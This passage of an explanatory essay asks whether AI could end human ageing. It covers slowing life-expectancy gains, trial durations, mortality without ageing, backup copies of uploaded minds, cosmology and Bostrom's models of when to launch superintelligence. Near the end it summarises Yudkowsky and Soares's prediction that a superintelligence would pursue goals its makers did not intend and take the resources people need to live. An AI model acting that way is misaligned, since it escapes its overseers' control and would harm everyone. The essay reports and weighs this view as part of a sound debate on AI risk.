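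Life expectancy in the eight countries and Hong Kong rose by an average of 6.5 years over the period, according to Healio's *Advances in life expectancy have slowed* (2024). That is about 0.22 years per year. In the most recent decade, every population gained more slowly than in the 1990s, and most gained less than 0.2 years per year. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an article on the longevity news site lifespan.io, reports that Hong Kong and South Korea did slightly better than the rest and that American gains had almost stopped even before COVID-19.

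On average, about 5% of girls and 1.8% of boys would reach 100. Hong Kong had the highest figures, at 12.8% and 4.4%. Olshansky's team thought it would be optimistic to expect 15% of women and 5% of men to reach 100 in most countries this century, unless someone develops drugs that slow ageing.

They counted life extension as "radical" if life expectancy rose by about 0.3 years a year, a pace some demographers had expected to continue. According to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*, they calculated that if this had happened, 6% of Japanese women would live to 150 and about one in five would pass 120.

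The team also calculated that raising men's life expectancy from 82 to 83 would require death rates 9.5% lower at every age, while raising women's from 88 to 89 would require rates 20.3% lower. The Gompertz formula gives a reduction of 8 to 10% for each extra year. That agrees with the men's figure but is only about half the women's, which may depend on something the formula leaves out.

Demographers have since disagreed about how much of this slowdown is real. Vinicius and Migliano, in the preprint *Human life expectancies are still rising*, pointed out that the older optimistic claim was about the country with the highest life expectancy each year, and reported that this record is still rising in a straight line. Patricio and Baudisch (2026), in *Evidence on Slowing Progress in Longevity*, analysed the yearly gains in the women's record since 1836. They found that the average gain stayed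 at about 0.18 years per year and only the size of the fluctuations changed. They put the probability that this average changed in the last ten years at under 1%, but ten years of data can't reveal much either way.

*Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) compared 450 regions of Western Europe from 1992 to 2019. In the regions with the lowest life expectancy, men's yearly gain fell from 129 days in the 1990s to 59 in the 2010s. The highest regional life expectancy kept rising at a roughly constant rate, about two and a half months a year for men and one and a half for women. The slowdown was strongly associated with deaths between ages 55 and 74, which most people in these countries already survive. So at least part of the slowdown comes from regions failing to match what others have achieved, which a biological ceiling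 would not explain.

The evidence that life expectancy gains are slowing is stronger when demographers follow people by year of birth. In *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025) used six methods to forecast how long people born between 1939 and 2000 will live in 23 rich countries. For people born from 1900 to 1938, life expectancy in the leading country rose by 0.46 years with each successive birth year. The forecasts put the later gain at 0.22 to 0.29 years, or 37 to 52% slower, and no cohort is forecast to average 100. Some of the methods had been too pessimistic when tested on people born from 1919 to 1938. But in Switzerland, where the researchers broke the slowdown down by age, more than half of it came from deaths before age five. So few of those deaths remain to be prevented that faster progress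 at older ages would only partly make up for the loss.

The dispute matters less to the claim about AI than it seems to. Even the hopeful demographers describe life expectancy gains of about 0.18 to 0.25 years per year, far below the one year per year that escape velocity requires. The pessimists describe a world without treatments for ageing. De Grey told lifespan.io that he accepted the data in the 2024 paper but objected to its title, which calls breakthroughs implausible without giving any basis for saying so. The objection is fair, because past death rates can't show how likely a new kind of medicine is. Olshansky doesn't rule out such medicine either. He told the news service of his university, UIC, that the limit is "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall" (*Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*).

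In the best-known expert forecast on the subject, the biologist Steven Austad bet Olshansky in 2000 that someone already alive would live to 150. Both agreed that this would take a breakthrough in the biology of ageing, probably by the middle of this century. Austad told lifespan.io that the 2024 paper "changes nothing about our bet". Matt Kaeberlein, another researcher on ageing, thinks that without treatments from such a breakthrough, individuals can live to at most about 120 to 130, and the average lifespan of a population can reach only around 100.

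### Trials that have to wait for people to age

The writer Thomas Ramge argues in *The End of Ageing* (2025) that even if a therapy extended human life by half, proving it would take at least 50 years. That is true of the full extension, since researchers can't confirm that treated people live to 120 until some reach that age. Showing that a drug slows ageing at all takes less time.

If a drug halved the slope b in men from age 70, on the American curve used above, 13.0% of untreated men and 11.7% of treated men would have died after five years. A trial would need about 10,000 men in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. After ten years the figures would be 29.6% and 24.2%, and about 1,100 men in each group would be enough. A ten-year trial of ordinary size could therefore show that such an extremely good drug works. A weaker drug would need a longer trial or many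 more people, and success in men of 80 would not show that the slope stays lower at 110. AI could design the trial and analyse the results very quickly, but the trial would still need ten years of follow-up.

Researchers hope to avoid waiting for survival data by using biological clocks as stand-ins. In *The mediating role of epigenetic ageing*, an analysis of older Americans, people had shorter life expectancies when they showed faster ageing on three clocks based on chemical marks on DNA (PhenoAge, GrimAge and DunedinPACE). But on two versions of an earlier clock, Horvath's, people who seemed unusually young for their age also had shorter life expectancies.

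An aging clock can predict death and still be useless for testing drugs. Grey hair predicts death too, but dyeing it doesn't make anyone live longer. *Fasting-mimicking diet causes hepatic and blood markers changes indicating reduced biological age* estimates a diet's effect on life expectancy without having observed whether the dieters lived longer. The estimate comes from putting their biological ages into an equation fitted to a national survey with up to 23 years of death records. It assumes that lowering someone's biological age reduces the risk of death as much as naturally having a lower one does.

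To validate an ageing clock, researchers need trials showing that drugs that turn the clock back also save lives. The first such trial takes as long as the trial the clock is meant to replace. Stored blood from finished trials might shorten the wait, because the deaths have already happened, but few of those trials tested a drug aimed at ageing. With a validated clock, researchers could test later drugs much faster, although a clock that worked for one kind of drug might still give wrong results for another.

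Experiments on short-lived animals also save time, and there is good evidence that ageing in these animals responds to treatment. A worm experiment takes only weeks, and *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* recounts that silencing a single gene can nearly double a worm's lifespan. But these results are hard to carry over to people. No treatment has come close to doubling a human lifespan, and even in worms the timing matters. *Strong inhibition of insulin/IGF-1 signaling in early-mid adulthood compresses morbidity* reports that blocking the same signalling pathway in later life makes worms age faster. A drug that worked this way would be no use to people who are already old.

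### Scarce data and slow feedback

Some sceptics doubt that AI would know which treatments to test in a trial. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, made this case in an Effective Altruism Forum post on 17 March 2026, *Artificial Superintelligence is not going to magically cure all diseases and 'solve longevity'*. He gave two reasons why the success of language models doesn't carry over to medicine.

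One obstacle is a lack of data. AI companies trained their models on billions of examples of text, images and music, and Miller argues that nothing similar exists for the chemistry of human bodies. Reading every paper on ageing wouldn't fill the gap, because papers summarise what researchers chose to measure. An AI would need detailed measurements from people of many ages, ancestries and medical histories, and privacy laws make those hard to collect.

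His other reason is that feedback in medicine can be slow. When a chatbot writes a bad paragraph, a person can see it in seconds, and companies use such judgements to improve the model. The harm from a treatment may take decades to appear, and AI can't learn quickly by trial and error when it has to wait that long for each result.

The data objection is partly right. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had spent decades working out. AI can do a lot with a collection like that, but biologists haven't built one for most of what happens in an ageing body. Miller goes too far if he means that large collections of human data can't exist, since UK Biobank holds genetic and medical data on half a million consenting volunteers. But even it mostly tracks how people age normally, and it can't show what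 an untried treatment would do to them.

Optimists reply that an AI could produce its own data by running huge numbers of experiments at once on cells, slices of tissue and miniature organs on chips. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI and Retro Biosciences tested their redesigned proteins this way, and each test took far less time than a trial in people. More experiments would provide much more data of this kind, but they would help less with slow feedback, because a dish of cells has no heart or immune system and can't show what happens to a whole person after 30 years.

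The boldest reply is that a superintelligence could simulate the body and run a decades-long trial inside a computer. Its defenders compare this to weather forecasting, which works without following every molecule of air. Miller answers that biology has no equations like those of the weather, and that its processes range from femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second) to decades. Simulating 50 years one femtosecond at a time would take about 1.6 × 10²⁴ steps. A useful simulation would have to skip nearly all of that detail, and researchers would have to check its shortcuts against real bodies. This reply has the least evidence behind it, because no simulation has yet predicted how a new treatment changes human lifespan.

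### From a working treatment to a treated population

Even a proven cure for ageing would help only the people who received it. Ramge notes that American and European regulators do not approve drugs for ageing itself, because the law doesn't treat ageing as a disease. Companies therefore test their drugs on particular illnesses, as Insilico did with lung fibrosis and Life Biosciences with glaucoma. A drug approved for one illness might also slow ageing, but its makers would have less reason to pay for the long trial needed to prove it. Ramge also expects the first therapies to be very expensive, perhaps affordable only to billionaires or to rich countries' health systems.

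Regulators and insurers could change their rules quickly for a treatment that plainly worked, and Amodei's example of the COVID-19 vaccines supports this. But even existing medicine reaches people very unequally. In 2014 the richest 1% of American men lived almost 15 years longer than the poorest 1%, according to lifespan.io, and for women the gap was ten years. Income affects health in many ways besides access to treatment, so medicine alone could close only part of these gaps.

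Patricio and Baudisch suggest that slow uptake may be why life expectancy has risen so steadily. On their hypothesis, the leading countries can turn discoveries into longer lives only as fast as they can pay for them, train staff and change institutions, so many more discoveries would not raise the yearly gain very much. They call this only one possible explanation and leave it for future work to test. If it is right, AI would have to speed up hospitals and governments as well as laboratories to raise the yearly gain substantially.

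### How much of the delay is thinking

The disagreement is about how much of the time needed to develop a treatment for ageing would be spent thinking, which more intelligence could shorten, and how much would be spent waiting, which it could not. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, argued that anyone who thought people might cure cancer by 2200 should expect a good chance of a cure within years of the arrival of AI that can do human research work. That follows only if thinking would have taken up most of the years before 2200.

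Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, shows how sensitive the answer is to the share of time spent waiting. If waiting makes up a fraction w of the total time, and AI makes the thinking s times as fast, the whole process becomes 1/(w + (1 − w)/s) times as fast. Even if thinking took no time, the process would be only 1/w times as fast. The last column of the table applies this limit to the historical gain of 0.25 years per year.

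| Share of the time that is waiting | Largest possible speed-up | Years of life gained per calendar year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 times | 2.5 |
| 25% | 4 times | 1 |
| 50% | 2 times | 0.5 |
| 75% | 1.3 times | 0.33 |

For AI to speed up biological research tenfold, as Amodei expects, the share of research time spent waiting, w, can be at most a tenth. Reaching escape velocity requires w to be at most a quarter. Scientists can lower w by running trials in parallel or finding quicker measurements, and a clever AI would look for more ways to lower it.

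Nobody has measured w, and individual cases suggest opposite conclusions. The long delay before CRISPR seems to have been mostly thinking time, but rentosertib's trials are taking much longer than its design did.

Experiments on old mice could help show whether thinking or waiting is the main obstacle to treating ageing, because mice age quickly and the experiments do not need a drug regulator's approval. One attempt at de Grey's test, tripling the time that healthy older mice have left to live, would take about three years. If thinking is the main obstacle, AI that can do a biologist's whole job should succeed within a few attempts. If it succeeded but human treatments still took decades, waiting would be the obstacle. If it kept failing in mice, the length of human trials could not explain the failure, and the hypothesis that medicine can repair ageing would be in doubt.

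If a treatment slows ageing in people, the treated group's death rate should take clearly longer than eight years to double. *Developing criteria for evaluation of geroprotectors*, a set of standards for anti-ageing drugs, lists a longer doubling time as the expected sign of slower ageing.

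## Why people would still die if ageing ended

If medicine overcame all these obstacles and the risk of death stopped rising with age, people would still die from accidents, infections and violence. The death rate among today's young adults gives a rough idea of how often, because hardly any of them die of ageing.

### A life of about 1,400 years

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, supposed that rejuvenation treatments could hold everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a developed country, about 0.07%. People would then live roughly another 1,400 years on average. His range for that age group runs from 0.05%, which corresponds to 2,000 years, to 0.08%, which corresponds to 1,250.

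| Years after the hazard stops rising | Share of people still alive |
|---|---|
| 150 | 90% |
| 990 | 50% |
| 3,300 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.09% |

Lifespans would be far more unequal than they are now. Most people in rich countries die between about 65 and 95. Without ageing, a tenth of people would die in the first 150 years and another tenth would live for more than 3,300 years, and nobody could predict who would be in which group.

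Bostrom estimates that 170,000 people now die each day. If all 8 billion people had a 0.07% chance of dying each year, about 15,000 would die each day. A complete cure for ageing would therefore prevent roughly nine deaths in ten, if poorer countries also became as safe as rich ones.

Bostrom called his figure conservative because superintelligence could also reduce deaths unrelated to ageing. But the figure is optimistic in another way, because it comes from recent death records, which cover too few years to include the worst wars and epidemics. Someone who lives for 1,400 years would probably face several. The Black Death killed perhaps a third of Europe's population in the fourteenth century. A catastrophe that killed only a tenth of all people once every 500 years on average would add about 0.02 percentage points to the yearly risk of death and cut the mean remaining life from 1,400 years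 to about 1,100.

### The causes of death that would remain

In the United States, accidents, suicide and murder are the leading causes of death among people in their early twenties. With ageing gone, they would be among the main causes for everyone. AI might reduce some causes much more than others:

- Self-driving cars, safer machinery and quicker emergency care could prevent many accidents. But some of the risk is voluntary, and people who enjoy motorcycles might go on riding them.
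- Better treatment for depression could prevent many suicides. It might make no difference to people who decide, after several centuries, that they have lived long enough.
- Infections, inherited disorders and the cancers that strike young people are medical problems, so an AI that could cure ageing could probably cure many of them too. Microbes would keep evolving, however, and new infections would keep appearing.
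- Murder and war are harder to predict. Bostrom hopes that superintelligence would help governments to avoid wars and counter new biological weapons, but he also warns that somewhat weaker AI could help more people to make such weapons. AI itself might become a cause of death.
- Better telescopes and spacecraft could protect people from asteroids. Nobody knows how to stop the eruption of a supervolcano.

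If AI prevented 90% of these deaths, the mean remaining life would rise to about 14,000 years. Preventing 99% would raise it to about 140,000. Each further gain would be harder, because the yearly risks from separate causes roughly add up. A single cause that killed one person in 100,000 each year would limit the mean to about 100,000 years, even if AI had eliminated all the others.

### What living forever requires

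The chance of living forever is about e^(−H), where H is the sum of the risks of death in all future years, so it is above zero only if H is finite. To live forever, a person has to survive each year in turn. The chance of that is the product (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)…, where h₁ is the risk in the first year, h₂ in the second, and so on. When these risks are small, 1 − h is almost equal to e^(−h), so the product is close to e^(−H).

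*Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) considers a hazard that falls in proportion to 1/t^α, where t is the time elapsed and α sets how quickly the hazard falls. The total hazard over all time is finite only if α is greater than 1. The table shows how much α matters for someone whose hazard starts at 0.07% a year.

| How the hazard changes | Chance of being alive after 1 million years | After 1 billion years | Forever |
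|---|---|---|---|
| It stays constant | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0 |
| It falls to a half after 100 years, a third after 200, a quarter after 300 and so on (α = 1) | 52% | 32% | 0 |
| It falls to a quarter after 100 years, a ninth after 200, a sixteenth after 300 and so on (α = 2) | 93% | 93% | 93% |

In the middle case, people would become safer every year, but all of them would still eventually die. In the last case, nearly all the danger would come in the first few thousand years, and anyone who survived them would probably never die.

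A person with one body can't meet this condition. Sandberg and Armstrong point out that no treatment can prevent every random event. Their example is a head that spontaneously "quantum-tunnels" away from its body. The chance of that is absurdly small but never zero, and over an infinite time any constant risk, however small, is fatal.

### Backup copies of an uploaded mind

Uploading might avoid the problem if a restored copy counts as the same person, which many people dispute. In the earlier example of Moravec's scheme, the chance of losing all three copies of a mind in the same year was one in a million. Because this risk stays constant, the mind would still die eventually, after about a million years on average. Sandberg and Armstrong asked how quickly the number of copies would have to grow for the mind to have a real chance of lasting forever.

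They first showed that one extra copy per time period is enough, and then that far fewer will do. A number that grows with the logarithm of time is sufficient, for the following reasons:

1. Let µ be the chance that any one copy is lost in a year. If the losses are independent, and a surviving copy quickly replaces each lost one, the chance of losing all n copies in the same year is µⁿ.
2. Let the number of copies grow as n = c·ln t, where c is a constant. The chance of losing them all in year t is then µ^(c·ln t), which is the same as 1/t^(c·ln(1/µ)).
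3. This has the form 1/t^α, with α = c·ln(1/µ). The total risk is therefore finite if c·ln(1/µ) is greater than 1.

If each copy has a 1% chance of being lost each year, ln(1/µ) is ln 100, or about 4.6. Setting c = 2/ln 100 makes α equal to 2, and the formula becomes n = 2·ln t/ln 100. That gives 3 copies at year 1,000 and 6 at year 1,000,000, with one more copy added each time the elapsed time grows tenfold.

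Since the number of copies must be whole, a mind could start with three copies and add a fourth at year 10,000, a fifth at year 100,000 and so on.

| Years | Copies | Chance of losing them all in a given year | Chance of losing them all during the whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10,000 | 3 | 1 in a million | 1% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 4 | 1 in 100 million | 0.09% |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.009% |
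| 1 million to 10 million | 6 | 1 in a trillion | 0.0009% |

Each period is much longer than the one before but contributes much less risk. Over an endless series of periods, the risks add up to about 1.1%, so the mind would have almost a 99% chance of never dying. The upkeep would also be modest, since a mind with six copies would have to replace one about every 17 years.

If copies were added at half this rate, one for each hundredfold increase in time, the yearly risk would fall only as 1/t (the middle case in the earlier table), and the mind would eventually die.

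### Events that destroy every copy

The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, though it can tolerate some failures that aren't independent. If a mind had ten copies and five of them always failed together, those five would count as one, and the ten would give as much protection as six independent copies.

A mind with backup copies can't survive indefinitely if there is a constant risk of losing all the copies at once, which engineers call a common-mode risk. Suppose an event that would destroy every copy has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year. With three copies, the total risk is about two in a million a year, and the mind lasts 500,000 years on average. A fourth copy raises this to about 990,000 years. More copies would add little, since even a billion couldn't raise the average above a million years. Sandberg and Armstrong expected common-mode risks to outweigh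 the risk of losing the copies one by one.

Such an event might be the explosion of a star that all the copies orbit, or a war in which someone tries to destroy them. A fault in the system that detects and replaces lost copies could have the same effect. Sandberg and Armstrong suggested running several such systems independently, with another system to replace any that failed. That would reduce the risk from equipment faults but wouldn't stop an enemy who was looking for all the copies.

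A mind restored from an old backup would lose everything it had experienced since, so backup copies need regular updates. But the system that sends the updates could also send a virus or a corrupted file to every copy. Keeping some copies around other stars would help to isolate them, but a copy 100 light years away would always be at least 100 years out of date, and it would still contain any flaw in the original.

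Making enough copies is the easier part. The scheme needs their number to grow only with the logarithm of time, and the speed of light limits growth to the cube of time, which is vastly faster. It is harder to keep reducing the risk that all the copies are destroyed together, fast enough that the total risk over all time is finite. Nobody has shown how a civilisation could achieve this, and all the copies would still depend on the same universe continuing to support them.

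### Whether the universe allows endless life

The distant future of the universe makes no practical difference to someone with one body. At a 0.07% risk of death each year, the chance of living even 100,000 years is less than one in 10³⁰. That future would matter to a mind or civilisation that had brought every other risk under control, because stars burn out and a finite store of energy seems bound to run out.

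Dyson (1979) worked out in *Time without end* how life might go on forever with a finite amount of energy. He assumed that consciousness depends on the structure of a brain and not on its material, so life could move into colder and colder bodies as the universe cooled. On his assumptions, a mind at half the temperature thinks at half the speed but uses a quarter of the power, so each thought takes half as much energy.

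The difficulty is waste heat. The power a cold body can radiate falls with the cube of its temperature, while the heat it produces by thinking falls only with the square. Below a certain temperature, it would produce heat faster than it could radiate it. Dyson's solution was for life to hibernate, being active for a shrinking fraction of the time and continuing to radiate heat while it slept.

In Dyson's worked example, the temperature and the active fraction both fall in proportion to 1/t^(3/8). The speed of thought, averaged over waking and sleeping, depends on the active fraction times the temperature, so it falls as 1/t^(3/4). Energy use depends on the active fraction times the square of the temperature, so it falls as 1/t^(9/8). As with total hazard, the total over all future time is finite only if the exponent is greater than 1, so the total amount of thought is infinite while the total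 energy is finite. For a society as complex as present-day humanity, Dyson estimated the energy needed from now to eternity at about what the Sun gives off in eight hours. But life would become extremely slow. The universe would have to become 10,000 times older for the total amount of thought to grow tenfold.

Dyson's plan requires life to grow colder forever. He was writing when cosmologists assumed that the expansion of the universe was slowing down. After astronomers found that it was speeding up, the physicists Krauss and Starkman argued in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that the plan would fail. The simplest explanation of the acceleration is a cosmological constant, an energy of empty space that doesn't thin out as space expands. In such a universe, distant galaxies move permanently out of reach, and within a little over two trillion years nothing outside our supercluster of galaxies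 would be detectable. Space also keeps a faint, constant temperature, and nothing can stay colder than that without using energy for refrigeration. Once life can't get any colder, each thought uses at least a fixed amount of energy, so a finite supply allows only a finite number of thoughts.

Krauss and Starkman also raised objections that don't depend on the acceleration. A hibernating civilisation needs an alarm clock to wake it, and any clock built from a finite number of parts will eventually break because, again, the risk of failure never falls to zero. They also argued that a finite machine has a finite number of physical states, so it can't perform an infinite number of computations except by shuffling the same data forever. They estimated that the limits they had found were more than 10⁵⁰ years away and accepted that these might be of more philosophical than practical interest.

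Dyson (2001), in *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, conceded that digital life couldn't last forever. A digital system stores information in separate states with fixed energy gaps between them, and it freezes when the temperature falls far below those gaps. But he thought analogue life might last forever if it took the form of something like a vast cloud of electrically charged dust, because the number of states available to the cloud would keep growing as it spread out. On this view, an uploaded mind in an ordinary computer is certain to end. Analogue life would still face the constant temperature of an accelerating universe, though, and *The Beginning and the End* (2013) cites a later work by Dyson for the point that his plan fails if the acceleration continues.

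Whether Dyson's plan fails in every accelerating universe depends on the nature of dark energy, the name cosmologists give to whatever causes the acceleration. Freese and Kinney (2002), in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, found that if dark energy thins out even slightly as space expands, the background temperature can fall fast enough for the plan to work. They also offered an answer to the argument about finite states, though they called it speculative. They concluded that life could continue forever but that "any individual is doomed to mortality", because acceleration would limit the matter within reach, so a single mind could store only a finite number of memories.

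Recent measurements have made it less certain that dark energy is constant. DESI, an instrument on a telescope in Arizona, has mapped millions of galaxies to trace how fast the universe expanded at different times. Centrum.cz's *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě* reports that DESI's data, combined with measurements of exploding stars and of the radiation left over from the Big Bang, favour a changing dark energy by 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which set of exploding stars is used. Physicists normally require five to claim a discovery. Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) reports that a newer result has shifted part of the evidence back towards constant dark energy.

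Fading dark energy wouldn't necessarily help life last forever. In *Dark energy could be fading*, Schilling (2026) mentions a remote possibility that the expansion will eventually reverse and the universe will collapse. Tipler's scheme for immortality needs a collapse, but Dyson had calculated that life in a collapsing universe couldn't speed up its thinking enough to have infinitely many thoughts in the time left.

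DESI's full five-year analysis, due in 2027, could provide strong evidence that dark energy has changed, but no measurement can show how it will behave over the next 10⁵⁰ years.

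## Whether longer lives justify accepting the risk of AI

If AI would end ageing, delaying AI would mean that more people die before the treatment arrives. People who want AI companies to move faster make this argument, and people who want a pause have to answer it. The two sides disagree about how much risk of disaster would be worth accepting to get the treatment sooner.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom presented the most detailed version of the argument in February 2026, in the working paper that gave the figure of 1,400 years. The paper surprised many readers because his 2014 book *Superintelligence* had done much to spread concern about AI. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to dangerous surgery for a heart patient, which he thinks is a better comparison than the Russian roulette several writers had used. The surgery might kill the patient at once, but the disease will eventually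 kill the patient without it.

He counts only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. His calculations exclude future generations and digital minds.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, if all goes well, ageing ends and the average becomes 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

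(1 − x)·1400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97%.

The general version of the test is

x < 1 − (q0·m1)/(q1·m0).

The annual mortality hazard is m0 before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and m1 after a successful one (1/1,400, or 0.07%). The weights q0 and q1 represent quality of life before and after. Since 1/m is the mean remaining life, the formula compares the quality-adjusted years people have now, q0/m0, with those they could expect from a launch, (1 − x)·q1/m1.

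If life after the launch were twice as good, the threshold would rise from 97% to 98.6%. If success added only 20 years, the threshold would fall to 33%, which is still a very high risk to accept. A gain of 14,000 years, more than Bostrom assumes, would raise the threshold only from 97% to 99.7%.

### How long to wait

In practice people could also launch later, after more work on safety. Bostrom supposes that the risk starts at p0 and shrinks by a fixed proportion each year. If s is the continuous rate of that decline, the expected remaining life from a launch after t years is

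E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t)·(1 − p0·e^(−s·t))/m1.

The first term is the years people live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch goes well, times 1,400 years.

Waiting one more year lowers the risk of disaster but gives people another year in which to die of something else. These effects balance when the risk has fallen to

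p* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + s).

If the risk is already below p*, the model recommends launching at once. The table applies this formula to several cases.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk at which to launch (p*) | Wait if the risk is now 20% | Wait if it is 50% | Wait if it is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
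| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Launching at a 50% risk can be better than waiting if the risk falls very slowly. If it falls by only 1% of its current level each year, it would still be 33% after 40 years. By then about 63% of the people now alive would have died, assuming a constant death rate as the model does. Fast progress also favours a short wait, because the work is soon done. Waits are longest when the starting risk is high and progress is fairly slow.

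Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. Before AGI exists, researchers can only study its weaker predecessors. Once they have the real system, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He assumes that safety work advances very rapidly for the first weeks or months after AGI arrives, fast for about another year, at roughly its pre-AGI pace for several more years, and very little after that. A year of waiting just after AGI arrives therefore improves safety more than a year of waiting beforehand. On these assumptions, the best plan is often what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it widely.

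The recommendation depends heavily on that burst of progress, whose size nobody has measured. It also depends on whether the developers can study AGI safely and are willing to hold it back while competitors catch up.

The best date also varies from person to person. Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year. By the same formula, an 80-year-old with nine expected years left should want an immediate launch, while a 20-year-old with 60 years left should want to wait about 13 years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off, who include the old and the sick, would make the best date earlier.

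He doesn't claim that governments should act on these results. Nobody has the control over timing that he assumes in his models, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It might push the work into military programmes or less cooperative countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced dangerously fast once it ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent.

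### The case that everyone would die

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reach the opposite conclusion in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They predict that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Companies train AI systems instead of designing them line by line, so Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody could make sure that a superintelligence had the goals its makers intended. They expect it would pursue other goals and take the resources that people need to live. Engineers normally learn from early failures, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that they couldn't learn from this one because nobody would survive it.

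According to Bostrom, they want a treaty of unlimited duration that bans advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. They apparently still favour building superintelligence after a very long delay, and suggest that genetically engineered people of exceptional intelligence could help make it safe.

Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that a superintelligence would be able to cure ageing. On their view it wouldn't do so for us, and the people faster progress was meant to save would die sooner. If they are right about the risk, the simple test supports them, because a 99% chance that everyone dies leaves people an expected 14 more years of life instead of 40. But the timing model would still recommend launching eventually if safety work reduced that risk fast enough. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it would, and in particular that having the finished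 system would make the problem much easier. That disagreement matters more to the choice between a short pause and a long ban than the biology of ageing does.

Other people who take the danger seriously give much lower figures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's estimate of a 20% chance of catastrophe and Amodei's of 10 to 25%. These are personal judgements. A catastrophe might not kill everyone, so the corresponding values of x may be lower.

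### If rejuvenation is uncertain

The simple test assumes that a launch that doesn't kill everyone brings rejuvenation. Biology and medicine give several reasons to doubt that even a very capable AI could deliver it within the lifetimes of people now alive. Suppose that a safe launch leads to 1,400-year lives with probability r and otherwise leaves people with the 40 years they have now. The condition becomes

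(1 − x)·(1400r + 40(1 − r)) > 40.

Bostrom's paper gives no probability thresholds like those in the table. The last column adds the 3% discount rate that he uses in many of his models, under which people value a year of life 3% less for each year they have to wait for it.

| Chance that success brings rejuvenation (r) | Highest acceptable risk, no discounting | With 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
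| 100% | 97% | 44% |
| 50% | 94% | 28% |
| 10% | 77% | 7% |
| 1% | 25% | 0.8% |

Without discounting, only extreme doubt about rejuvenation would change the answer. A 1% chance of 1,400 years is by itself worth 14 years, so someone who put the risk of universal death at 20% would still gain from a launch if the probability of rejuvenation, r, were above about 0.7%. With discounting, 1,400 years are worth only about 1.8 times as much as 40 years, and r would have to be above about 32%.

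Whether longer lives justify the risk depends as much on how people value distant years as on whether AI can cure ageing. Many philosophers think it irrational to care less about a year of one's life just because it is far off. But most people wouldn't bet their remaining decades on a small chance of living for centuries, even at odds that raised their life expectancy. Bostrom allows for this in some models by making each extra year worth less than the one before. He rejects the stronger view that a life is complete at about 70, citing a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

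In many of his models, life is also twice as good after a successful launch. If that improvement came with or without rejuvenation, the discounted threshold at r = 10% would rise from 7% to 54%. Most of the case for accepting the risk would then rest on better lives rather than longer ones.

A delay in rejuvenation would lower the threshold for acceptable risk less than a failure to achieve it. If rejuvenation were certain but came 20 years after the launch, the threshold without discounting would be about 95%. If AI only halved the death rate at every age, which would add about eight years of life, the threshold would be 17%.

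### Future generations

Extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later from existing. Bostrom, who showed in a 2003 paper that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made humanity's survival more likely, left this consideration for future work. He has since told critics that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it may deserve some weight alongside others. He also told them that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations.

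The best time to launch depends heavily on whether we consider only people now alive or humanity as a whole. For humanity, the main danger of waiting is that another disaster ends it first. Suppose the chance of that is 0.1% a year, a successful launch would almost remove it, and safety work cuts the AI risk by 10% a year. Under the timing formula, it is then best for humanity to wait until the AI risk is about 1%, compared with 19% for people now alive. From a starting risk of 50%, that would take 38 years instead of nine. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that people who value their own survival should accept more risk.

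Even modest concern for later generations changes the result. In the same example, people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make extinction less likely would wait almost 20 years, by which time the risk would be about 6%.

### Killing most people to save the rest

Bostrom notes that x can also stand for the expected share of people who die at the launch. A critic pointed out that killing 97% of the population for certain would then pass the simple test if the other 3% each lived another 1,400 years, because the average remaining life would be 42 years, two more than now.

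He replied that the test shows only when life expectancy rises, and that calling a 97% risk acceptable on that basis would be highly misleading. The test ignores fairness and the declining value of extra years, which his later models partly include. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology proceed, even if the numbers are the same.

This answers the objection to the 97% figure, but the later models can also recommend launching at a substantial risk. A 19% risk would be equivalent to killing about a fifth of humanity for certain. The critic argued that anyone who cares at all about the future should find the gamble worse, because only the killing would leave survivors to rebuild. Life expectancy alone can't justify treating the two differently, though Bostrom's moral distinction might.

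### Curing ageing without superintelligence

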